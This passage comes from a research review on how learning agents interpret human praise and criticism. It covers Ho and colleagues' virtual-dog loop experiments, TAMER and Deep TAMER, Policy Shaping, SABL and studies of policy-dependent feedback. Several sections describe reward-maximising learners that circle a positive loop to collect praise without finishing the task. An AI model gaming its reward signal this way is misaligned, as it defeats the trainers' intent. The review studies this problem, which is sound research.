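Two perfect days may not be enough for a trainer to stop praising, so Experiment 2b gave 41 new participants a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop on day 12. Rewards for the correct steps shrank further, to about 0.43, but not to zero. The loop's average total was no longer detectably positive, at +0.19 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55).

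Ho and colleagues nevertheless count both experiments in favour of communication. They argue that a trainer who wanted to break the loop could easily have pushed its total below zero, and that the experiment tested only one of the possible loops. Both points are fair, but their chosen test came out positive twice and then did not after the longest training, which is the direction the incentive hypothesis predicts. The shrinking rewards are also hard to explain by strict action-signalling, because going up from tile 2 is as correct on day 12 as on day 2. Policy-dependent feedback, which changes with what the learner already does, would explain the decline better. Participants had the information to give such feedback, since their daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with its scripted ability.

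### Training learners that respond

The scripted dog could not exploit loops in anyone's feedback. In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, people trained live learners instead. Each experiment had 180 new participants, divided among six learners.

| Learner | How it learns | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, model-free | Learns the value of each step by trial and error, much like forming a habit | Neutral |
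| Reward-maximising, model-free | Same | Optimistic, so it tries unfamiliar steps |
| Reward-maximising, model-based | Knows the map and plans the most rewarding route | Neutral |
| Reward-maximising, model-based | Same | Optimistic |
| Action-signalling | Infers the target policy by Bayes' rule | All 2,592 policies equally likely |
| Action-signalling | Same | Only the 398 policies that would be best if every tile were worth +1, 0 or −1 |

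Training lasted ten game days, each of which ended at the house or after ten steps, just enough for one lap of the six-step loop and the four-step walk home. Participants used five buttons instead of a slider, and their promised bonus depended on how well the learner performed alone afterwards. The dog made a random move one time in five in 3a and never in 3b. In 3c the learner was Alex, a four-year-old boy muddy from playing outside, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

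Ho and colleagues first checked that the task was teachable by running 1,000 simulated trainers per learner, each with a fixed strategy. One strategy rewarded the learner for entering the house by the path and punished it for going backwards or into the garden. This strategy taught all six learners, including the two action-signalling ones. The other strategy rewarded every correct step and punished every other step. It worked mainly for the action-signalling learners.

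The human trainers' results looked like those of the second strategy. All six learners came to stay on the path, and Ho and colleagues detected no difference between them in doing so over the last four days of 3a. But only the action-signalling dogs consistently went into the house, while the reward-maximising dogs stayed outside and collected praise.

Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner took fewer than seven steps, which on this grid means four or six. They report estimates from a logistic regression, which models the odds of success, rather than percentages. The estimates below compare the action-signalling learners with the reward-maximising ones, with standard errors after the ± sign.

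| Experiment | Advantage of action-signalling learners | Growth of the advantage per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, dog with random moves | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| 3b, dog without random moves | 1.71 ± 0.39 | 1.03 ± 0.19 |
| 3c, child with random moves | 0.40 ± 0.09 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |

A positive number means that people succeeded more often with the action-signalling learners. Its size depends on how Ho and colleagues coded the comparison, so the sign and standard error are easier to interpret than the magnitude. All six numbers are too far from zero to be plausibly explained by chance (p < 0.001 for each).

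Among the reward-maximising learners, those better at maximising reward were harder to teach. People had less success overall with the planners than with the trial-and-error learners in all three experiments, and less with optimistic learners than with neutral ones in both dog experiments. The weaker reward-maximisers did better because they stayed near the target route, where they earned a modest amount of praise, and never found the loop that earned the most. Knox and Stone's weaker planner had the same advantage in the maze with the pit.

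Trainers who watched a dog pace outside the house for days had time to change their approach. Ho and colleagues checked whether they cut their praise for the three correct steps before the door, as trainers using praise as an incentive should. They found no sign that people cut it more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones. In Experiment 3a, the planners, which exploit praise best, even received slightly more of it than the trial-and-error learners.

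Knox and Stone's maze results may be compatible with those of Ho and colleagues, even though trainers of the most far-sighted robots mostly punished more than they praised. Knox and Stone compared totals of praise and punishment, and a robot that runs in loops takes more wrong steps, so it will receive more punishment even from a trainer who always judges each step the same way. Ho and colleagues compared feedback on the same steps across learners, which is a cleaner test of whether people adapt their feedback.

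### Other ways to produce a loop

The weak point in the argument is still step 3, that people who mean their feedback as an incentive will avoid loops. Randløv and Alstrøm certainly meant their numbers as rewards, but they created a loop anyway, and their simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. Ho and colleagues concede that such loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. An online worker with no training in the subject might well intend an incentive and create a loop by mistake.

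The preference questions help only in part. They show that participants could tell when a dog would like a sequence of feedback, since 35 of 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. But someone can believe that a dog would enjoy the sequence as a whole without believing that it would plan a detour through the garden to get it. A trainer who thinks dogs live in the moment can reward every good step as an incentive and see no danger in it. She would be right if the learner were myopic, because the two readings of feedback then coincide.

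Experiment 3 best answers both objections, because participants could watch the loop happen and stood to lose a bonus if the dog never went in. But their persistence shows only that they didn't solve the problem. They may have been sending a message, or they may have been confused and kept pressing the same buttons. Their success with the action-signalling learners doesn't show that they were sending a message either, because the simulated trainers who used incentives taught those learners too.

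The experiments firmly rule out the idea that people design competent incentives for far-sighted learners. The best available explanation of the pattern is that people are consciously sending messages, which fits the fifteen action-signallers in Experiment 1a well but the state-trainers less well. Ho and colleagues present the two models as descriptions of learners rather than of their participants, and they expect that people often mix the two strategies. They also note that praise is not an arbitrary sign. If it were, people could just as easily agree to use shocks for "correct", which seems absurd because praise is itself pleasant.

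A designer can act on the results without knowing whether the trainers meant their feedback as an incentive or as a message. The feedback identified the right steps well enough for a learner that looked for them, but it misled a learner that tried to accumulate as much of it as possible.

The evidence comes from one nine-tile grid and from online workers who knew that the dogs and the child were virtual. The workers had no attachment to the learners and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. Ho and colleagues ask whether real parents create loops that their children learn to exploit, but they leave the question open. They do argue, by elimination, that dogs and children probably read feedback as a message at least some of the time, because both are good at maximising rewards and yet people manage to teach them with praise and punishment. This argument depends on the assumption that parents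 and dog owners behave like the participants.

### What learners should make of praise

If trainers use feedback to send messages, learners should be able to interpret them. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) asked how a learner should respond to praise, leaving aside how people actually respond.

Ho and colleagues' analysis depends on the difference between reward and value. Evolution has largely fixed which experiences are rewarding, such as the taste of honey, but value is learned. Opening the jar has value because honey follows, and if the shop stops selling honey, the walk to the shop loses its value. Praise is conventionally treated as another reward, like honey. Ho and colleagues argue that a learner does better to take it as information about value, a sign that the action leads toward something good even if nothing good has happened yet.

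One of their examples is Maria, a toddler trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave the room. Maria keeps trying and eventually opens it. If the encouragement had been the reward, she should have lost interest when it stopped, just as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. Like Maria, the action-signalling learner keeps what it has learned after the praise ends, because silence doesn't change its odds of choosing an action. A reward-maximising learner treats silence as a reward of 0 and gradually unlearns the step.

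The example illustrates the argument but cannot prove it, because Maria might have kept trying without encouragement simply because the box interested her. The message also differs slightly from the one in the 2019 paper, where feedback shows which policy the trainer has in mind. In the 2017 account, feedback shows how good an action is, and the learner can adopt that estimate as its own.

The same account may explain why field researchers found surprisingly few cases of animals using reward and punishment to change each other's behaviour, although theorists had predicted it would be common. An animal that gets bitten has to work out which of its recent actions provoked the bite. Ho and colleagues propose that people are unusually good at this kind of inference about others' intentions, and that this is why evaluative feedback is widespread among humans.

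There is also direct evidence that human learners interpret feedback instead of merely enjoying or disliking it. In research that Ho and colleagues review, praise encouraged people when the teacher did not know their ability, but discouraged them when the teacher did. Their own 2019 model cannot reproduce this because its feedback depends only on whether the action was correct, not on what the trainer believes about the learner. Other studies in the review found that rewards people experience as an attempt to control them reduce their interest in an activity, while rewards that show them they are competent increase it.

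Punishment is a harder case for the communication hypothesis because it seems to work by hurting. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) compared harmful punishments with harmless ones that still carried a message. In the first experiment people expected the harmless kind to be just as effective, and in the second they sometimes preferred it. The third showed that people readily look for the message in a punishment, and the fourth showed that they expect learning to depend on how easy the message is to infer. These findings about people's expectations are good evidence of how they choose punishments, but they don't show that offenders learn as much from a harmless punishment as from a harmful one.

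A punishment can also carry a message about the person who gives it. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* is a formal account in which people deciding whether to punish also consider what observers will conclude about their values and motives. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes an experiment on the observers. Participants read about an authority in an imaginary society who punished someone, then judged how wrong the act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was. How much their opinions changed depended on their prior beliefs about the authority and the act. The action-signalling learner doesn't account for such beliefs about the trainer. It uses the same β for every trainer, although it ought to use a smaller one, which gives feedback less weight, when the trainer may be biased.

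### How people put a message together

When people have other ways to communicate, they seem to keep praise and criticism for learners who already have some idea of the task. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), teachers wrote whatever they liked to human learners, in 104 pairs that each played ten games. Evaluation appeared in 63% of the games, descriptions of what was desirable in 34%, and outright instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to describe first, to correct specific behaviour, and switched to evaluation as the learners' scores improved. The dog's trainers could only evaluate, so they had to do so from the first step.

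Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, started from the 2019 conclusion and asked how people structure feedback when they can teach only through feedback. Their 243 participants tried to guide a learner towards one object out of 64. The objects differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern, each with two possible settings. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1. Participants could respond only on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

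The learners were scripted, and they all made the same first three choices. By the third, they had the right shape and colour. On the fourth, every learner chose an object that again shared two features with the target, but not the same two:

| Learner | Features correct on the fourth choice | Average feedback (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Shape (correct twice before) and pattern (new) | −0.27 |
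| Incidental | Colour (correct once before) and pattern (new) | −0.93 |
| Novel | Tone and pattern (both new) | −1.32 |

All three choices were equally close to the target and worth the same single point, so a trainer who graded only the choice would have graded them alike. A trainer who wanted to convey as much information as possible would have praised the novel learner most, for finding two new features at once, but participants praised that learner least. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers use feedback to establish common ground, first making sure the learner has understood what the teacher has already confirmed and then building on it.

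If that is right, the action-signalling rule is too simple, because the feedback on a choice depends on what the teacher thinks the learner believes. But in this design, the feature the learner had got right twice was always shape, and the one it had got right once was always colour. A teacher who considers shape more important than colour, and colour more important than tone, would produce the same ranking without considering the learner's beliefs.

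## Feedback as a judgement of the action

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the trainers' feedback identified the right steps well enough for a learner looking for that information. A learner can use such feedback without inferring the trainer's intentions. It can treat each signal as a label on the action it has just taken, learn which actions earn good labels, and take those. The designer must then assume that the label depends only on the state and the action. Under this assumption, a trainer who praises the dog for going right from tile 4 today will praise that step just as much next week, however well the dog behaves by then.

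### Predicting the trainer's response

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is the plainest algorithm of this kind. They suppose that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in her head, a number for how much she approves of action a in state s. The learner cannot see H. It can only collect examples of it, one per button press, and fit an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), to them. Fitting a function to examples with known answers is called supervised learning. At every time step the program runs the same loop:

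1. Collect any feedback, h, that has arrived since the last step.
2. Subtract the predicted feedback for the last action from h. The difference is the error.
3. Adjust the model slightly to make the error smaller.
4. Look at the new state and take the action with the highest predicted feedback.

When no feedback has arrived, the program goes straight to the last step. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may have looked away or stopped because she is satisfied.

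Suppose the dog's model stores one number for each action on each tile. Every number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the feedback each time the dog takes that action. On tile 4, the dog first goes down into the garden. The trainer gives −1, so Ĥ(tile 4, down) drops to −0.5. On its next visit the dog goes left, receives −1 again, and Ĥ(tile 4, left) also drops to −0.5. Only Ĥ(tile 4, right) is still 0, so the dog goes right next. It receives +1, and Ĥ(tile 4, right) rises to 0.5. From then on it goes right, into the house, every time.

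The dog tried all three moves without random experimenting, because criticism lowered the predicted approval of each bad move below that of the alternatives. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but they expected it to fail when the trainer doesn't know some of the good actions. The prediction for going right is only half the trainer's real approval. This does no harm, because the learner only needs to rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer.

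Most tasks have too many states for such a table. Knox and Stone described each state by numerical features and predicted the feedback as a weighted sum of them, so feedback on one Tetris board also changes the predictions for similar boards.

The learner has to attach the feedback to the action, not just to the state. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that a version of TAMER that predicted approval from the state alone showed no appreciable learning. To teach this version, a trainer would have to rank all the states against one another through her feedback. When the feedback is attached to actions, she only has to correctly rank the few actions available in each state.

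### Matching a late signal to the right action

In Tetris, where each action places one piece, the learner acts less than once a second, so the trainer can respond to every move. In Mountain Car, where a car sits between two hills, the learner acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a person has seen an action and pressed a key, the learner has taken several more.

Knox and Stone drew on William Hockley's measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button, and assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. Their program doesn't guess which single action the trainer meant. It gives every recent action a share of the credit, equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

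credit for an action = the integral of f(x) from x = t₁ to x = t₂

Here f is the assumed distribution of the trainer's delay, and the action began t₂ seconds and ended t₁ seconds before the key press. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone took every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, the credit divides like this:

| When the action happened | Share of the credit |
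|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the key press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

The shares add up to 1. The program compares h with the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by their shares, and spreads the correction in the same proportions. Some of the credit goes to actions the trainer didn't mean, but over many key presses the actions she did mean receive more of it. For fast tasks in general, Knox and colleagues proposed a hump-shaped curve that peaks within a fraction of a second and then declines. They also suggested fitting it to each trainer with a short reaction test.

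TAMER assigns feedback only to earlier behaviour. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. The owner objects to what the dog is about to do, but TAMER would treat the shout as a judgement of the staring.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

A learner that gets its reward at the end of a game of checkers has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit. Reinforcement learning exists largely to solve this problem, which it does by adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already takes an action's later consequences into account when she gives feedback. She may criticise a checkers move that loses no piece, because she can see that it will lose the game. Her signal is then closer to the value of the action, Q(s, a), than to the reward r. A learner that added later signals to it would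 count the same consequences twice, so TAMER uses a discount factor of 0.

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to Dorigo and Colombetti, who in 1994 set the discount factor to zero so that human signals would act as immediate responses to the learner's actions.

A learner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to loop beside the door, and in Knox and Stone's discounting experiments the myopic robots were the most reliable.

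But TAMER depends on the trainer having weighed an action's consequences. If she can't see where an action leads, the learner can't find out, because it has no other source of information about the future. Knox and Stone say TAMER might need changes for tasks in which the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. A trainer can also know where an action leads and still grade something else. Ho and colleagues' state-trainers praised steps along the path in both directions, so a TAMER dog on tile 3 would have no way to tell whether to go right or back down.

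The trainer's standards may also change. Knox and colleagues conjectured this in the same year as TAMER, with the example of a dog learning to touch a circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, later only for touching it, and later still only for touching it high up. They add that nobody keeps praising a high-school senior for knowing long division. They therefore chose a model that keeps adjusting to recent feedback. This lets the learner follow a trainer who changes her mind, but it also lowers the predicted score of a correct step when the trainer merely praises it less. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a robot trained with TAMER forget what it had learned.

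### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris and nineteen trained it on Mountain Car. They had one key for positive feedback and one for negative. Knox and Stone told them to get the learner the highest score they could, but told them nothing about how it learned. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program.

By its third game, the Tetris learner was clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone set this beside programs that had learned from the game's own score:

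| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at best | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any of the others, but its final performance was thousands of times lower than the best of theirs. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they didn't think they could make the learner any better. The count of three games also slightly understates the training needed, because it leaves out the time each person spent learning to teach on two earlier learners.

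In Mountain Car, each trainer completed three runs of twenty attempts, and Knox and Stone discarded the first run as practice. They compared the human-trained cars with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for the best total score after three attempts and the other for the best after twenty. The human-trained cars beat the version tuned for three attempts throughout. They beat the version tuned for twenty for the first five attempts, then did about as well as it did. The cars trained by the five best trainers beat both versions, and those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for twenty. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

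Human labels therefore gave a fast start, but a well-tuned program with access to the real score could catch up or go much further. Knox and Stone drew the same conclusion and proposed relying on the trainer early and on the environment's reward later. Najar and Chetouani report that Knox and Stone then tested eight ways of combining the two. One of them adds Ĥ to the environment's reward with a weight that shrinks over time. While that weight is large, the predicted praise counts as reward again, and the problem with loops returns.

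### Bowling from the screen

A weighted sum of features works only if someone has chosen good features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts the trainer's feedback from the raw images of an Atari bowling game. The player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Even after days of training, reinforcement learning programs had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 on this game.

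The learner's input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Nobody can press a key often enough to train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues made two changes. Before any human took part, they used images from random play to train the front of the network to compress screens into 100 numbers and then reconstruct them. The trainer's feedback then only had to train a small network on top. They also stored every feedback signal with the actions it might refer to, and the program updated from this store every ten time steps, whereas people gave feedback about once every 25.

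Nine people each played two games, practised training for ten minutes and then trained a new learner for fifteen. On average, the learners passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and the score of a professional game tester after fifteen. Six of the nine learners ended up outscoring their trainers. A learner that copies demonstrations can't normally outperform its demonstrator, but a person giving feedback only has to recognise a better throw. Another nine people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and it failed to learn a useful policy, as did two standard deep reinforcement learning programs in the same fifteen minutes.

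These results come from small groups on a single game, and each trainer's own score rests on two games. A side study of delay, with eight further trainers, is more informative about how labelling works in practice. Warnell and colleagues had assumed that a signal could refer to anything from a fraction of a second to four seconds earlier, with every delay equally likely. When they switched to the hump-shaped curve, the learners did worse. The trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw. The hump-shaped curve gives actions that old about 1% of the credit, while the flat window gives them more than half.

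These trainers watched the result of the throw and then reported it, whereas the argument for a discount factor of 0 assumes that they judge the throw by foreseeing its result. Looking one step ahead still worked because the result arrived within four seconds and the window reached back far enough to include the throw. In a game where the consequences take a minute to appear, a trainer with the same habit would label the wrong actions.

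Later work in this line simplified the trainer's feedback. In *FRESH* (2020), trainers say only whether an action was good or bad, because this is easier than giving a number, and they can answer "not sure" or skip. They can also label states separately from actions, which would let state-trainers praise the state itself. Most of the field moved to pairwise comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train learners from clips of the learners' behaviour. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that this method needed a simulator and around ten million steps of practice, while theirs needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop.

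### Policy Shaping and the consistency of the trainer

TAMER's model predicts the trainer's numerical feedback but doesn't account for how reliable the trainer is. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues introduced Policy Shaping, which models this reliability explicitly. The trainer says only "right" or "wrong", and the designer assumes that each label is correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency.

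Suppose she has called an action right p times and wrong n times. If the action really is right, the probability of that record is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. With even odds at the start, the two combine into a formula that *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) sets out, in which Δ = p − n:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

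If a trainer has a consistency of 0.8 and has given an action two more positive labels than negative ones, the probability that the action is optimal is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With a single label, the probability is 0.8 if the label is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. A trainer with a consistency of 0.5 is guessing, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels she gives. A treat from the trainer of the action-signalling learner, which multiplied the odds by 7.4, has the same effect as one positive label from a trainer with a consistency of 0.88.

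Policy Shaping combines the trainer's feedback with what the learner has learned from the environment's reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability that the learner would choose it on experience alone by the probability that the trainer considers it correct, then rescales the products to add up to 1. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) uses the same rule. Suppose the dog's own experience on tile 4 gives 0.2 for going right and 0.4 each for going left and going down. The trainer has called going right correct twice and each of the others wrong once. The products are 0.188, 0.08 and 0.08, and after rescaling the dog goes right with probability 0.54.

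*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classifies this method as feedback as reward. That label doesn't fit where loops are concerned because, as with the action-signalling learner, the number of signals only changes the dog's confidence in a step.

In tests with computer-generated feedback, Policy Shaping beat other methods, and Cederborg and colleagues confirmed in 2015 that it works with human trainers. However, the designer has to know C. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) examined the effect of getting C wrong, using a small version of Pac-Man and eight simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A learner that estimated each trainer's consistency did clearly better than one that assumed 0.8 for everybody, and a wrong assumption could do severe damage. For example,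 if a trainer's real consistency is 0.2, an action she has twice called right is right with probability 0.06, but a learner that assumes 0.8 calculates 0.94. If the learner knows her real consistency, she is as useful as a trainer with a consistency of 0.8, because the learner can do the opposite of what she says.

The formula treats errors in labels as independent, so mistakes should average out with repetition, but people often repeat the same mistake. Estimating C doesn't fix this. A state-trainer who calls the step back from tile 3 to tile 2 "right" will do so every time, and after five such labels at C = 0.8 the learner puts the odds that the step is right at 1,024 to 1.

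Researchers have since used the name "policy shaping" for other methods. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) uses it for a method in which the learner treats a trainer's correction as defining a set of acceptable actions, then shifts its probabilities into that set over several updates. A correction carries more information than a verdict, and treating it as a set relaxes the assumption that each state has only one right action, which is also easy to make with Griffith and colleagues' labels.

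### What silence means

TAMER and Policy Shaping both ignore the moments when the trainer does nothing, and Cobot's designers counted them as a reward of zero. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) treats them as evidence. It starts from dog trainers who give many treats and rarely punish. A dog with such a trainer can take a missing treat as a sign that it did something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds suggests that it did well.

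They sorted trainers into four types, according to whether a trainer responds to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones:

| Type of trainer | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Silence suggests | Sessions in the volunteer studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually criticism | Little | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually nothing | A wrong action | 125 |
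| Punishment-focused | Usually nothing | Usually criticism | A correct action | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Little | 3 |

Their algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning or SABL, gives each trainer three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that she misjudges an action. The other two are the probabilities that she stays silent, μ⁺ after an action she thinks is correct and μ⁻ after one she thinks is wrong. The chance of silence is then

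- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong

Suppose a trainer never misjudges an action and stays silent after 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. Her silence is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, so it is 9 to 1 evidence that the action was correct. If the dog on tile 4 considers its three moves equally likely to be correct, moves right and hears nothing, the probability that moving right is correct rises from one third to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.82. If she misjudges one action in twenty, the ratio falls to about 6 to 1. For a reward-focused trainer with the two percentages swapped, silence is 9 to 1 evidence that the action was wrong.

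The interpretation of explicit feedback doesn't depend on the type of trainer. Praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by (1 − ε)/ε, whatever the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. This is the same update as Policy Shaping with a consistency of 1 − ε. SABL keeps only the last signal after each action, so that a trainer can correct an accidental one, and ignores the signal's strength.

### Teaching a dog to chase rats

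In the user studies, a cartoon dog stood in a field while rats approached from twelve points around the edge, one every two seconds. The dog could run up, down, left or right, and the trainer had to teach it to run towards the rat. The dog's actions had no effect on where the next rat appeared. The task was therefore a series of separate choices in which the discount factor plays no part, so the studies with people provide no evidence about loops.

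The comparison learners kept an average score for each move and chose the move with the highest score. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants trained at least one learner to the end. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as zero (p < 0.01).

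SABL's advantage must come from how the programs handled explicit signals, for instance because SABL kept only the last one while the others added them all up. Its reading of silence can't explain the gap, because the version in that study assumed a balanced trainer, for whom silence carries no information, and so ignored silence just as the TAMER-like learner did.

The second study, with 43 people of whom 26 finished at least one session, does test the value of silence. Here Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with I-SABL, which works out the trainer's type as it goes along. Once explicit feedback has settled the right answer for some of the rats, the program can check how often the trainer stays quiet after right and wrong moves there, and use the pattern elsewhere. Each action gets a score:

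α × (positive signals − negative signals) + β × (silences)

The bracket on the left is Policy Shaping's count. The weight β is positive if the trainer seems punishment-focused, negative if she seems reward-focused and near zero if she seems balanced. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two performed equally well until the dog had learned three quarters of the answers. This fits the explanation, since the dog has to know some answers before it can learn what the trainer's silence means.

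SABL itself did worse in the second study than in the first, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the participants. The second group came from dog-training forums, where people are commonly taught to reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, and a learner that expects a balanced trainer discards most of what such people tell it. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, 446 of the 519 sessions in the three studies that varied the learner's appearance were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. Loftin and colleagues left out sessions in which the learner got fewer than half the answers right, and since some of these learners ignored silence, the filter may have removed some reward-focused trainers. Even so, what trainers mean by silence depends on whom the designer recruits.

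The trainers made few errors. Counting only explicit signals, the volunteers mislabelled about 8.5% of actions and one Mechanical Turk group about 3.4%, so their consistency, as Policy Shaping defines it, was above 0.9. But the task was easy, since anyone could see where the rat was.

### Mistaking the type of trainer

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues used simulated trainers to test the algorithms on a sequential task, where each action affects later states. The task was set on a 15 by 15 grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle. The learner assumed that the target policy was the best one for some combination of goal and obstacles, which left 192 candidates. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner settled on the target policy. The last three columns are for SABL with fixed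 assumptions about the trainer.

| Real trainer | I-SABL | Believes balanced | Believes reward-focused | Believes punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

A learner that assumes a balanced trainer learns nothing from silence and takes more than twice as long as one with the correct belief. A learner that assumes the opposite of the truth usually never learns the correct actions, because it interprets silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL is nearly as fast as the learner with the correct belief in the first two rows of the table and slower in the third. These trainers generated their feedback from the same model that the learners use to interpret it, so the table shows how useful silence is when that model is correct.

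It also shows that a punishment-focused trainer needs to give little explicit feedback. A learner that interpreted her feedback correctly needed 11 explicit signals on average, against 51 for the corresponding reward-focused trainer. As the learner improves, she has less to punish, and her more frequent silence confirms that its actions are right. However, human trainers taught this way in only 6 of the 227 volunteer sessions and 4 of the 519 on Mechanical Turk.

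When trainers are reward-focused, as many are, treating silence as a sign of error carries a risk that the rat studies could not reveal, because people in those studies ended the session when they were satisfied. Elsewhere, a satisfied trainer may just stop pressing the button, as Cobot's users seem to have done. Suppose a learner believes that its trainer praises 90% of the actions she thinks correct, criticises 10% of those she thinks wrong, and misjudges one action in twenty. Two rewards raise the odds that a step is correct by a factor of 361. Each silence after that divides the odds by about 6, so four in a row are enough to cancel both rewards and make the learner think the step is probably wrong, although the trainer was happy with it. SABL cannot represent a trainer who has gone quiet because the lesson is over, and it assumes that a trainer keeps the same habits throughout. About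 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study fitted that assumption. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced, and Loftin and colleagues suggest that these people began to single out the dog's mistakes once it was mostly right.

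## Feedback as a comment on progress

TAMER, Policy Shaping and Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning all leave the learner's current behaviour out of their model of the trainer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* calls such models policy-independent. In policy-dependent feedback, the trainer's response to an action changes with how the learner currently behaves. For example, a trainer might give a dog treats for a step if it has been doing something worse, but scold it for the same step from the same tile if it has learned to do better.

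Wang (2020) points out in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* that school grades work as comments on progress. A B pleases a student who usually gets a C and disappoints one who usually gets an A+.

In earlier studies, trainers often gave less feedback as the learner improved, which suggested that their feedback depended on the learner's policy. But MacGlashan and colleagues saw that tiredness would explain this just as well. Tiredness makes a trainer give feedback less often but gives her no reason to punish a step she would otherwise have praised, so they looked for feedback that changed sign.

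### One step, three dogs

In the experiment, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog on a grid of two rows and five columns. The dog had to reach the yellow tile as fast as possible without touching the green ones.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free | free | free |
| Bottom row | free | start | green | green | yellow (goal) |

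MacGlashan and colleagues told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. A good dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal in five steps. An alright dog also avoided the green tiles, but it first stepped left, away from the goal, and needed seven steps.

Participants then watched three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant "do nothing". The dog followed a script that the ratings did not affect. In the first two episodes, it behaved as participants had been told it would. In the third, every participant's dog took the alright route, so they all saw the same mediocre first step to the left. The table shows how they rated that step.

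| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Ratings after a bad dog differed from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), and those two did not differ detectably from each other. A policy-independent model cannot explain this because it predicts the same rating in all three groups.

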